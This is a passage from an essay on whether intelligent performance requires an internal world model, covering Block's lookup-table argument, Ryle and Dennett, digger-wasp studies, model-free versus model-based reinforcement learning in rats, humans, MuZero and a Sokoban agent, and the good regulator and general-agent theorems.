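McDermott thinks this is where the argument fails. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table by rules that preserve its replies, and nobody would have to think up the answers. He regards the table as an optimised version of the original, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. He argues that if we would credit the original with mental states, we should credit the table with them too. He suspects that people conclude otherwise because they look at the trivial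 program that searches the table and ignore the table.

Someone could convert the corridor counter into a table by running it on every legal walk of up to 100 moves and recording its answers. The table would give the same answers as the counter, but it would have no count to reset. So a conversion can preserve performance without preserving an internal model that an experimenter can find and change. McDermott could still be right about intelligence, but only if intelligence can survive the loss of such a model.

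### The weight of an intuition

Our reaction to a table with 10^750 branches may be unreliable, because nobody has ever encountered one. Block had earlier relied on a similar reaction to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. He imagined a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing one small part of the work. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, it would seem just as absurd that the molecules around you made up somebody's experience. Block agreed that this changes one's intuitions, and that it is dangerous to appeal to an intuition without asking what produces it.

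He thinks we judge the table machine stupid because its process is so simple. It only matches strings and copies out the next sentence. He says that this process lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. He does not think he has to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition.

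The comparison with paper clips makes Block's second premise look safer than it is. Paper clips are familiar objects that do nothing lifelike, whereas the table would do everything at a keyboard that a person could do in an hour. A critic could reasonably ask what richness is and why the table could not have it. Richness might consist in having an internal model of what the conversation is about, though Block does not propose this.

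### Tests of unlimited length

A table of any fixed size eventually runs out, so a critic could object that Block has refuted only a badly designed test, and that intelligence is the capacity to continue indefinitely. Block replies that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The critic may answer that people could go on forever if it weren't for boredom, distraction, limited memory and death. But this requires him to distinguish the mechanisms that process language from those that handle memory and motivation, so he has to accept that internal organisation matters. Block also describes a table that never runs out, because the programmers keep adding to its strings during the test, without ever seeing what the judge types.

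A table that grows for ever is not a finite machine, so it does not contradict the result that a finite machine must track the walker's position to be right about walks of any length. The corridor also shows that the distinction between bounded and open-ended capacities does not depend on a theory of the human mind, since the counter can continue indefinitely, unlike a table of fixed size. But no finite series of tests could show that a capacity is open-ended, because a large enough table would pass them all. Someone has to look at how the system works or rely on an argument about what could have produced the behaviour, and to that extent Block is right.

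### From possible machines to feasible ones

The argument succeeds in the separability sense for tests of any fixed length. A machine with no model of its subject matter could in principle converse sensibly, even if McDermott is right that such a machine might be intelligent.

By Shieber's figures, nothing that talks sensibly for even a minute can be a complete lookup table, so Block's machine does not show that a machine someone could build would perform well without an internal world model. According to Millière and Buckner, today's language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, but they are not literally "Blockheads", as philosophers call Block's machine. The models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that was not in their training data.

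A machine too small to be a lookup table does not necessarily have a model. It has to produce many different replies from the same parts, but it could do that with heuristics. Block himself suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. It would not be perfect, but people in a long test also misread questions, lose interest and complain. Millière and Buckner describe a similar suspicion that language models succeed by interpolation, doing well on inputs sufficiently like their training examples and failing on the rest. Storage limits rule out the table, but they leave open whether the machine uses heuristics, interpolation, models or a mixture of these. Deciding requires evidence about the particular system, or a proof that wide enough success is impossible without a model. A recent theorem about general agents is claimed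 to provide such a proof under certain conditions.

In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed building feasibility into the definition of intelligence, by defining it as the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block welcomed this as a concession to psychologism, since it sets a condition on the internal process, but argued that the condition fails. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of Block's table may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our own minds may only postpone it. Shieber's later figures weaken the first objection, because a complete table postpones the explosion only for seconds, and a machine with enough added tricks to last an hour is no longer just a table.

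Block had another reason to reject the amendment, and it bears on whether the two ways of performing differ in mechanism. He imagined a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of your psychology and a description of your present state of mind. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the computer works out from the theory that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says so. The robot may avoid an explosion of search, and it has an extremely detailed model of you, but Block still thinks it arguable that it has no thoughts of its own. To support this, he replaces the computer with a small person who reads only Chinese and follows a manual, a variation on John Searle's Chinese room. He concedes that he has only sketched the argument.

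If he is right, unintelligent systems that talk well need not share a mechanism, and the Martian example already showed that intelligent systems need not share one either. So his argument rules out one mechanism without dividing the rest into two kinds. It supports a distinction, in the category sense, between systems that are intelligent and systems that only behave as if they were. But this is not the distinction between systems with and without models, since the robot has a model and would still count as unintelligent, like the table.

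### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle would have objected to looking for intelligence in the causes of behaviour. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that when we call a performance intelligent, we are describing the person's capacities, skills and habits. Similarly, calling glass brittle means that it breaks easily, and brittleness is not a further event that causes the breaking. Ryle was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that a person who acts intelligently always considers a rule or theory first and then puts it into practice.

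Ryle argued that some acts are intelligent without any prior consultation of a theory. Suppose that a chess player's move is intelligent only if she first consults a maxim, such as "protect your king". She can consult a maxim intelligently or stupidly, since she may choose one that does not suit the position. By the same reasoning, she consults it intelligently only if she has first consulted another maxim about which maxims to use. She would have to choose that one intelligently too, and so on without end, so she could never begin to act intelligently.

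The argument is sound, but it refutes only the claim that every intelligent act must be preceded by another. Using a model need not be an intelligent act. The corridor counter reads its number in a fixed step that requires no intelligence, so no regress begins. Dennett made a similar point in *Brainstorms* (1978). He argued that a psychologist may explain an ability by imagining a clever assistant inside the head, provided that she then replaces the assistant with a team of stupider ones, and those with stupider ones still, until a machine could do each job.

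Ryle's regress therefore shows only that it is possible to perform intelligently without consulting a theory beforehand. A comedian can tell jokes well without being able to state any rules for it. But she may still have an internal model of her audience, and the regress does not show whether systems with models work differently from systems without them.

Ryle's positive view, that intelligence consists in what a person can do over a wide range of circumstances, does concern the category sense, and Block's table is a difficult case for it. Ryle tried to distinguish intelligent capacities from habits by arguing that a habit produces the same performance each time, whereas in intelligent practice earlier performances modify later ones. The table meets this condition within the hour of conversation it covers, because each of its replies depends on everything the two parties have typed so far.

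### Dennett's grades of comprehension

Dennett adopted much of Ryle's suspicion of inner theorising and combined it with Darwin's theory of evolution. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that competence normally comes before comprehension. By competence he meant the ability to do a job well, which is close to what task performance measures. (Cognitive scientists often use the word, as Millière and Buckner do, for an underlying ability of which performance is imperfect evidence.) Bacteria can find food and avoid poisons, although neither they nor the natural selection that produced them understood anything. An adding machine does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett inferred that comprehension consists of competences built up from simpler ones, and so comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that makes competence possible.

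Dennett distinguished four grades of creature. The simplest have fixed responses that selection has tuned. Those of the second grade try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Those of the third test possible actions on an inner model before they act, as in Craik's account of thinking, and those of the fourth also think with words and other tools from their culture. Dennett regarded these grades as steps in a gradual construction. But creatures enter the third grade by acquiring a transition model, so someone who believes in a difference of mechanism could accept his scheme and locate the difference at that step. The step may have evolved gradually, through creatures whose models were crude and seldom used, but the creatures at either end could still work differently.

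For thirty years, Dennett's favourite example of competence with little comprehension was the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in, apparently to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside, where her young will feed on it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett raised the possibility that humans are sphexish too, only less obviously.

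The evidence for the story was always mixed. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also found that wasps in a second colony of the same species pulled the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham found that an American *Sphex* did the same after the cricket had been moved several times. The book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left it out.

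Later studies gave mixed results. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a test of 31 wasps in which she moved the prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Such a wasp would have to learn a new way of turning if it skipped the visit.

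Experiments by Gerard Baerends and his wife around 1940 reveal more about internal models. They studied a related wasp that looks after several nests at once and brings caterpillars to each over several days. They replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could change the contents. The wasps adjusted how many caterpillars they brought according to what they had found on a single inspection, and the effect lasted all that day and into the next. In the terms used for the corridor, such a wasp has and uses a state representation of each nest. Yet when Baerends moved their caterpillars, wasps of the same species repeated their routine up to twenty times before they broke out of it.

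The digger wasp is therefore a better example of a mixture than of an animal that only performs. Dennett's general claim does not depend on the wasp, since bacteria would serve just as well, but the usual moral of the story does. Keijzer points out that people have drawn opposite morals from it. Fabre, who rejected evolution, took the repetition as a sign that instinct is fundamentally different from reason. Wooldridge and Dennett took it as a sign that minds in general, including ours, are made of mechanism. Counting how many times a wasp goes back into her burrow does not show which interpretation is right.

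In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three grades of understanding for artificial networks. At the lowest, a network connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it represents facts about the world and tracks changes in them. At the highest, it replaces memorised facts with a principle that connects them. Some networks appear to reach the highest grade during training, in a process called grokking. For a long time, such a network does well only on its training examples, apparently because it has memorised them. Then its performance on new examples improves sharply, and measures of its internal complexity, which rose during memorisation, begin to fall.

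This resembles merging the corridor table's branches until only the counter remains, except that training does the merging. It supports Dennett to the extent that the same learning process can take the same network from stored answers to a general rule. But the network seems to work differently and more simply afterwards, as one would expect if the mechanisms differ. And a general rule, such as the one for carrying in addition, need not be a model of anything outside the network.

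## Stored responses, predictive maps and planning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives, has a precise version of the distinction between performing well and using a model. A model-free agent stores a number for each action, reflecting how well that action has turned out, and picks the action with the highest number. A model-based agent uses a transition model to predict the result of each action and picks the action with the best result. Both can end up choosing perfectly if the world stays the same, but they behave differently when something changes.

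Both methods estimate an action's value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away counts for γ^k times its size. In Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When it takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

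Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket contains the prediction error, which is the gap between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes. The agent stores only the new estimate, so it has no record that s′ came after s.

A planning agent learns two other things, the immediate reward R(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state. When it has to choose, it calculates:

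Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The agent computes the values on the right by applying the same equation to each next state, then to the states that follow, until it reaches the end of the task or runs out of time.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. Door A leads through a passage to outcome X, worth 10, and door B leads through another passage to outcome Y, worth 5. Let γ be 1 and α be ½, and let every estimate start at 0. On its first trip through door A, a Q-learning agent collects 10 at the end and raises its estimate for the passage to 5. Its estimate for the door stays at 0, because going through the door brought no reward and led to a passage that the agent still valued at 0. The door's estimate rises to 2.5 on the second trip, 5 on the third and about 6.9 on the fourth. After enough trips through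 both doors, the estimates settle at 10 for A and 5 for B, and the agent chooses A.

Now suppose X becomes worthless. The agent learns this without going through a door, because an experimenter sets it down in each passage several times and lets it walk to the end. In a separate experiment, X keeps its value but the experimenter swaps the destinations, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. The agent again learns this from inside the passages. In both experiments, it should choose B when it is back in front of the doors.

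The Q-learning agent chooses A in both. It has corrected its estimates for the passages, but it updates a door's estimate only when it goes through that door, so its estimates for the doors are still 10 and 5. The planner chooses B in both because it recalculates each door's value from what it has learned about the passages and outcomes.

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method, the successor representation. For each action, the agent stores how many visits it can expect to make to each later state, with later visits discounted. Before the changes, door A has one expected visit to X and none to Y, and door B has the reverse. The agent stores the reward of each state separately and multiplies:

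Q(a) = Σ M(a, s′) R(s′)

Here M(a, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after action a. Once the agent has found X worthless, door A has a value of 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0 and door B has a value of 5, so the agent correctly chooses B. It fails after the swap because it still expects A to lead to X. It learns the expected visits by updates much like those of Q-learning, so the entries for each door do not change until it goes through that door.

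| | Stored values | Successor representation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | A 10, B 5: chooses A | A 10, B 5: chooses A | A 10, B 5: chooses A |
| X becomes worthless | A 10, B 5: wrongly chooses A | A 0, B 5: chooses B | A 0, B 5: chooses B |
| Destinations swap | A 10, B 5: wrongly chooses A | A 10, B 5: wrongly chooses A | A 5, B 10: chooses B |

*Reward Bases* shows why the method adapts easily to changed rewards. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step, and r the list of rewards. The state values are then V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, or V = Mr, where M = I + γT + γ²T² + … and I is the identity matrix. When the rewards change, an agent that has stored M needs only one multiplication to get the new values.

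But T and M both describe how the agent behaves at present. Suppose the passage behind door B has a side room that the agent has always walked past because it was empty. If someone puts a reward of 20 there and lets the agent see it, M still contains no expected visits to that room, so the agent keeps choosing A, whereas a planner would choose B. A successor representation can therefore fail after a change of reward too, if the change makes a new way of behaving worthwhile.

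### One line or several

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) call the difference between model-free and model-based behaviour on such tasks "categorical, and not a question of degree or learning speed". The Q-learning agent won't correct its choice of door until it has gone through a door again, however often it walks the passages, whereas the planner chooses correctly the first time.

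The successor representation shows that "model-based" covers at least two abilities. An agent can keep what things are worth separate from how to reach them, and it can keep a record of single steps that it can combine in new ways. An agent can have the first ability without the second, but this doesn't turn the distinction into a smooth scale, since in the example the successor representation passes one test outright and fails the other outright.

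In a sense, though, the successor representation still encodes the single-step transitions. The series for M sums to (I − γT)⁻¹, so T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, and anyone with an accurate M could recover the probability of every single step under the agent's current policy. The agent does not make this calculation or use its successor representation as a transition model.

Other methods make the boundary gradual. In Richard Sutton's Dyna, an agent stores values as in Q-learning but also updates them between real steps, using transitions that it remembers or generates from a learned model. After the destinations swap, the two-door agent has learned that the passage behind A is worth 5 and the one behind B is worth 10. Replaying its memory of each door once brings the values of both doors to 7.5. A second replay brings A to 6.25 and B to 8.75, and the agent chooses correctly. How well it copes with change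 therefore depends on how much time it has to replay. Russek and colleagues propose two similar repairs for the successor representation, either updating it by replay or computing it from a one-step model when the agent chooses.

Replay makes it unclear how much an agent relies on a model, more than whether it has one. In a world where every action has a single result, an up-to-date memory of which step followed which action is already a transition model. The Q-learning agent discards that information, so it cannot replay it.

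### Rats and spoiled food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson carried out the worthless-outcome test on rats in 1981. Their rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, while the rats had no access to the lever. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

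The test works only because the food is withheld. If pressing the lever had still delivered food, even a model-free rat would soon have learned to stop. With no food delivered, a rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

Rats do not always adjust, especially after long training, and researchers then say that the animal presses out of habit. There is evidence that such rats have still learned that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats pressed as much as before but went to the food tray less often. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others until the pellets returned, and then pressed less. The Q-learning agent would likewise correct itself after going through the door again.

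Animals with less training, or with a choice between actions, often behave like planners. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers, each for a different food. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less, even though neither lever was delivering food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, briefly trained mice also pressed less after 45 minutes of eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating another.

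Lesion studies summarised by Russek and colleagues suggest different mechanisms. Damage to a circuit through the dorsomedial part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, prevents rats from adjusting when an outcome loses its value, whereas rats with damage to a circuit through the neighbouring dorsolateral part still adjust, even after long training. Neuroscientists reasoned the same way about the patient H.M. But the two circuits have parallel structures and similar connections with the chemical messenger dopamine, so they may be two mechanisms of the same kind, carrying out much the same computation on different inputs.

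Devaluation tests can't distinguish a planner from a successor representation, because both adjust when an outcome loses its value. Tolman's latent learning experiments can't either, because putting food at the end of a maze changes only the reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* explores the successor representation as an explanation of latent learning. To distinguish a planner from a successor representation, an experimenter has to change which states lead to which.

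*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses a design for human participants that resembles the two-door example. People saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and had to choose between the two starting points. A planner would find both changes equally easy. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* discusses work by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, who found that people have particular trouble with changed transitions, as they would if they relied partly on a successor representation.

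### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment designed to detect model-free and model-based influences on the same choices. Seventeen people took part. On each of 201 trials, a participant first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Each option led to one of two coloured second-stage states, reaching its usual state 70 per cent of the time and the other state 30 per cent. The participant then chose between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. The chances of payment drifted slowly throughout the experiment, but the probabilities of reaching each state stayed fixed.

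The revealing trials are those in which the first choice leads to the unusual state and the participant wins there. Suppose option 1 usually leads to pink and option 2 to blue, but this time option 1 leads to blue and the participant wins. If she simply repeats whatever brought a reward, she will pick option 1 again. If she uses the transition probabilities, she should lean towards option 2, because a win that raises her estimate of blue's value by 10 cents raises the value of option 2 by 7 cents and that of option 1 by only 3.

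People's choices reflected both model-free and model-based values. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or unusual. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixed the two kinds of values, and the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 participants, and its interaction with the transition was positive in 10.

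Brain scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum usually follows prediction errors, and the prevailing theory assigned this activity to the model-free system. Daw and colleagues found that it reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, with a larger model-based share in people whose choices were more model-based. They took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner. The lesion studies in rats point to separate systems, however, and a brain scan can show that a region carries a mixed signal without showing where each part came from.

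People do not have fixed weights of 61 and 39 per cent. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that using the transitions earned people little extra money in the original task. Later versions reward it better. Studies still find mixtures of the two strategies, including *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a recent study of people with alcohol use disorder. Because the transition probabilities never change, a successor representation for the first-stage options could also produce the "model-based" pattern. The task therefore shows that people use information about where their choices lead, but not that they simulate the steps.

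### MuZero's model

Builders of artificial agents can decide in advance whether to include a model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, searches ahead using a model that it has learned. It matched the superhuman play of an earlier DeepMind program in Go, chess and shogi, which had searched using the real rules of each game.

MuZero's model consists of two networks. The first turns the current situation into a list of numbers. The second takes such a list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the immediate reward. A third network estimates the value of any list and makes a first guess at good actions. To choose a move, MuZero uses these networks to build a tree of possible futures, exploring the branches that look promising more thoroughly than the rest.

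During training, MuZero runs its model forward for several steps along a stretch of real play. It then adjusts all the networks so that the predicted rewards, values and action choices better match the rewards it received and the results of its own searches. This procedure doesn't require the lists of numbers to resemble the screen or the board. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right total rewards, whatever else it leaves out.

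A value-equivalent model can be adequate for one set of rewards but not for another. If X and Y were both worth 10 in the two-door example, the model could represent them as a single outcome without getting either value wrong. If X then became worthless, the model could not distinguish it from Y, and an agent that planned flawlessly with the model could still choose the wrong door.

Even at predicting reward, which it is trained to do, MuZero's model is accurate only over a limited range. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The models predicted total reward almost perfectly for a step or two, but their errors grew steadily over the five or ten steps used in training. The errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely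 to take.

He and colleagues then tested how much planning the model could support by itself. They removed the network that estimates values at the ends of branches, and in one version they also removed the guesses about good actions, so that the search was free to look anywhere. Free search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than with the real rules, and failed completely in the other two tasks. With the guesses restored, planning did modestly better than the guesses alone in two of the three tasks. The guesses apparently help by keeping the search on familiar paths, where the model is more accurate.

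The complete agents benefited a good deal from search, so the model did help, though some of the benefit may have come from the value network. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps the agent represent values and policies better. This agrees with the finding by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues that planning helped MuZero mostly during training and added little afterwards in most domains. The three tasks He and colleagues used are all less demanding than chess or Go, where long searches might matter more. Still, a component that engineers call a model may predict poorly what would happen if the agent did something new.

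### Planning that nobody built in

Some agents trained without a designated model behave as if they planned. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues built one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents of this kind learn from rewards alone and have no component for predicting the next state, but they run their network several times before each move. Such agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more puzzles when forced to wait before moving. But complicated heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

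To find out, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked inside one of these agents. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The definition does not require a separate model to make the predictions.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the agent's internal activity, whether the agent would later step onto each square of the 8 × 8 board, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether it would push a box off each square, and which way. Each probe used only the 32 numbers at the corresponding position in one layer of the network, and did far better than a probe that received the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they mostly formed connected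 routes from boxes to targets.

As the agent computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the agent began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

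The researchers also changed the agent's plans. They made levels with a short route and a long route, and added patterns to the agent's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. In levels with two routes for a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. The box result is more convincing because the success rate of random patterns on walking routes varied greatly from one pattern to the next.

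The evidence is therefore strong that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but weaker that it evaluates them, since it consists mostly of examples of plans improving. Bush and colleagues also did not isolate the rule the network uses to predict where a push will leave a box. The agent adapts its plans when walls appear or disappear, which resembles the swapped doors, except that the agent sees the whole board and does not have to remember the change. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

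"Model-free" thus describes how people built and trained this agent, not what it learned. If Bush and colleagues are right, it learned something that performs at least some of the functions of a transition model.

### Must the model be a separate part?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that engineers should build a world model into the agent. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, summarise the design he proposed in 2022. Its central component is a predictive world model that would fill in what the agent cannot currently observe and predict the results of imagined sequences of actions. Other modules would use these predictions to decide what to do.

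LeCun also proposed a way to train the model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel must predict even unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA system turns the present scene and the later one into lists of numbers, which can leave out such details, and learns to predict the later list from the earlier one. Unlike MuZero's model, it can learn before anyone has specified a reward, so it is less likely to merge outcomes that are worth the same.

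By 2026 LeCun had left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded a company, AMI, to build such models. It reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round of funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun argued that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He thinks a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

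Part of this argument concerns what a system learns from, and the two-door example has no bearing on whether text is enough. The other part concerns design, and here there is a reply. Zhu points out that a policy and a transition model can be two aspects of one prediction. If h is the agent's history, a its next action and o′ what it observes afterwards, then:

p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a)

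The first factor on the right is a policy, because it gives the probability of each action. The second gives the consequences of an action. A single network that learns to predict whole sequences of actions and observations learns both, without separating them. Text contains many such sequences, so a language model sometimes has to predict what a person will do next and sometimes what happens as a result.

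This shows that a network can predict consequences without a separate module, but not that it uses those predictions to choose its actions. A network could correctly predict that door A now leads to Y and still choose A. The Sokoban agent is better evidence for the reply, because changing its internal predictions changed its moves. LeCun could answer that this agent needed 250 million steps of practice at one small game, and that so much practice is impossible in the physical world.

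If an agent lacked only an accurate model of its environment, giving it one should help a great deal. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), using nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that process both language and images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment.

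Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in six of the nine models, stayed level in one, and rose by 1 point in GPT-5 and 2 in GPT-5-mini. How often a model used the copy did not explain the difference. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every case and had the largest drop, while GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of cases. When Qian and colleagues required simulation, average performance fell on every task. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulation's results.

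Some of the loss may come from the set-up. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, just as a real one does, so an agent that looks ahead has fewer turns left to act in. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5 did clearly better with the copy on two of the four tasks, rising from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban. The general result is still striking, because the copy gave the agents a perfect transition model, which a textbook planner could have used to avoid many of their mistakes, but they mostly lacked a policy for using it.

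Qian and colleagues think that agents will need training to use simulation well. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, instead trained language models to do the simulating themselves. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how computer terminals, search engines, phones and other environments would respond to an agent's actions. In its own evaluation, the team reports that agents that first practised this kind of prediction did better on seven benchmarks without consulting a separate simulator. The team also notes that predicting an environment's response exercises reasoning, factual knowledge and the handling of long texts, any of which could improve an agent's performance even if it never predicts the result of an action before taking it.

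## Whether general competence requires a model

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them from many simple components running in parallel, each connecting what the robot sensed to what it did. The components communicated little, so no central part held a description of the surroundings for the others to use. Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair does not need to store where the chair is, and a stored description may be out of date.

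Critics often accused Brooks of rejecting representation altogether. A later history of his paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him discussing this criticism. It also quotes him saying that traditional researchers thought a machine would need "an objective model of the world with individuated entities", which is much richer than a corridor counter.

Two theorems, published 55 years apart, appear to rule out a machine becoming competent at almost anything without a model of its environment, which would perhaps be possible if Brooks was right.

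### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered cases where a system's state and a regulator's response can both vary and together determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter has to hit a pheasant whatever angle the bird comes from and whichever way the wind blows.

They called regulation successful if the outcomes varied as little as possible. They measured variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

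Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that minimize the entropy of outcomes, the simplest one chooses its response by a function of the state, r = h(s). Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Making one response slightly more frequent and the other slightly less would make the outcomes more unequal in frequency, which lowers the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the two responses must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore drop one of them without raising the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves exactly one response to each.

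Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But nothing in the proof prevents h from giving the same response to every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep the light in a room constant and can open or close a heavy shutter. If it always keeps the shutter closed, the room is equally dark in all weathers and the entropy is zero. By the standard of the theorem, a closed shutter is a model of the weather. (It is also a perfect regulator, since entropy measures only how constant the light is and not whether anyone can read by it.)

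Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator's mapping from states to actions, called a policy in reinforcement learning, can be optimal without being random. This is true but has little to do with models. Watt's steam governor has such a mapping, but so does a valve rusted in place, because its setting is the same in every state.

Conant and Ashby saw part of the difficulty. They conceded that a needlessly complicated regulator could be just as successful without being a model, and that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that one could make almost any such claim true by choosing among them. They still concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

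### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of the good regulator theorem and prove a stronger result. They use "world model" to mean an approximate transition model, so a record of the current state does not count as one.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P_ss′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The corridor would qualify if its floor were slippery, so that a step right from position 2 reached position 3 only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise left the walker where it was.

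The agent receives goals as well as observations. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by a fixed series of operations, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot has to judge which is more likely to work.

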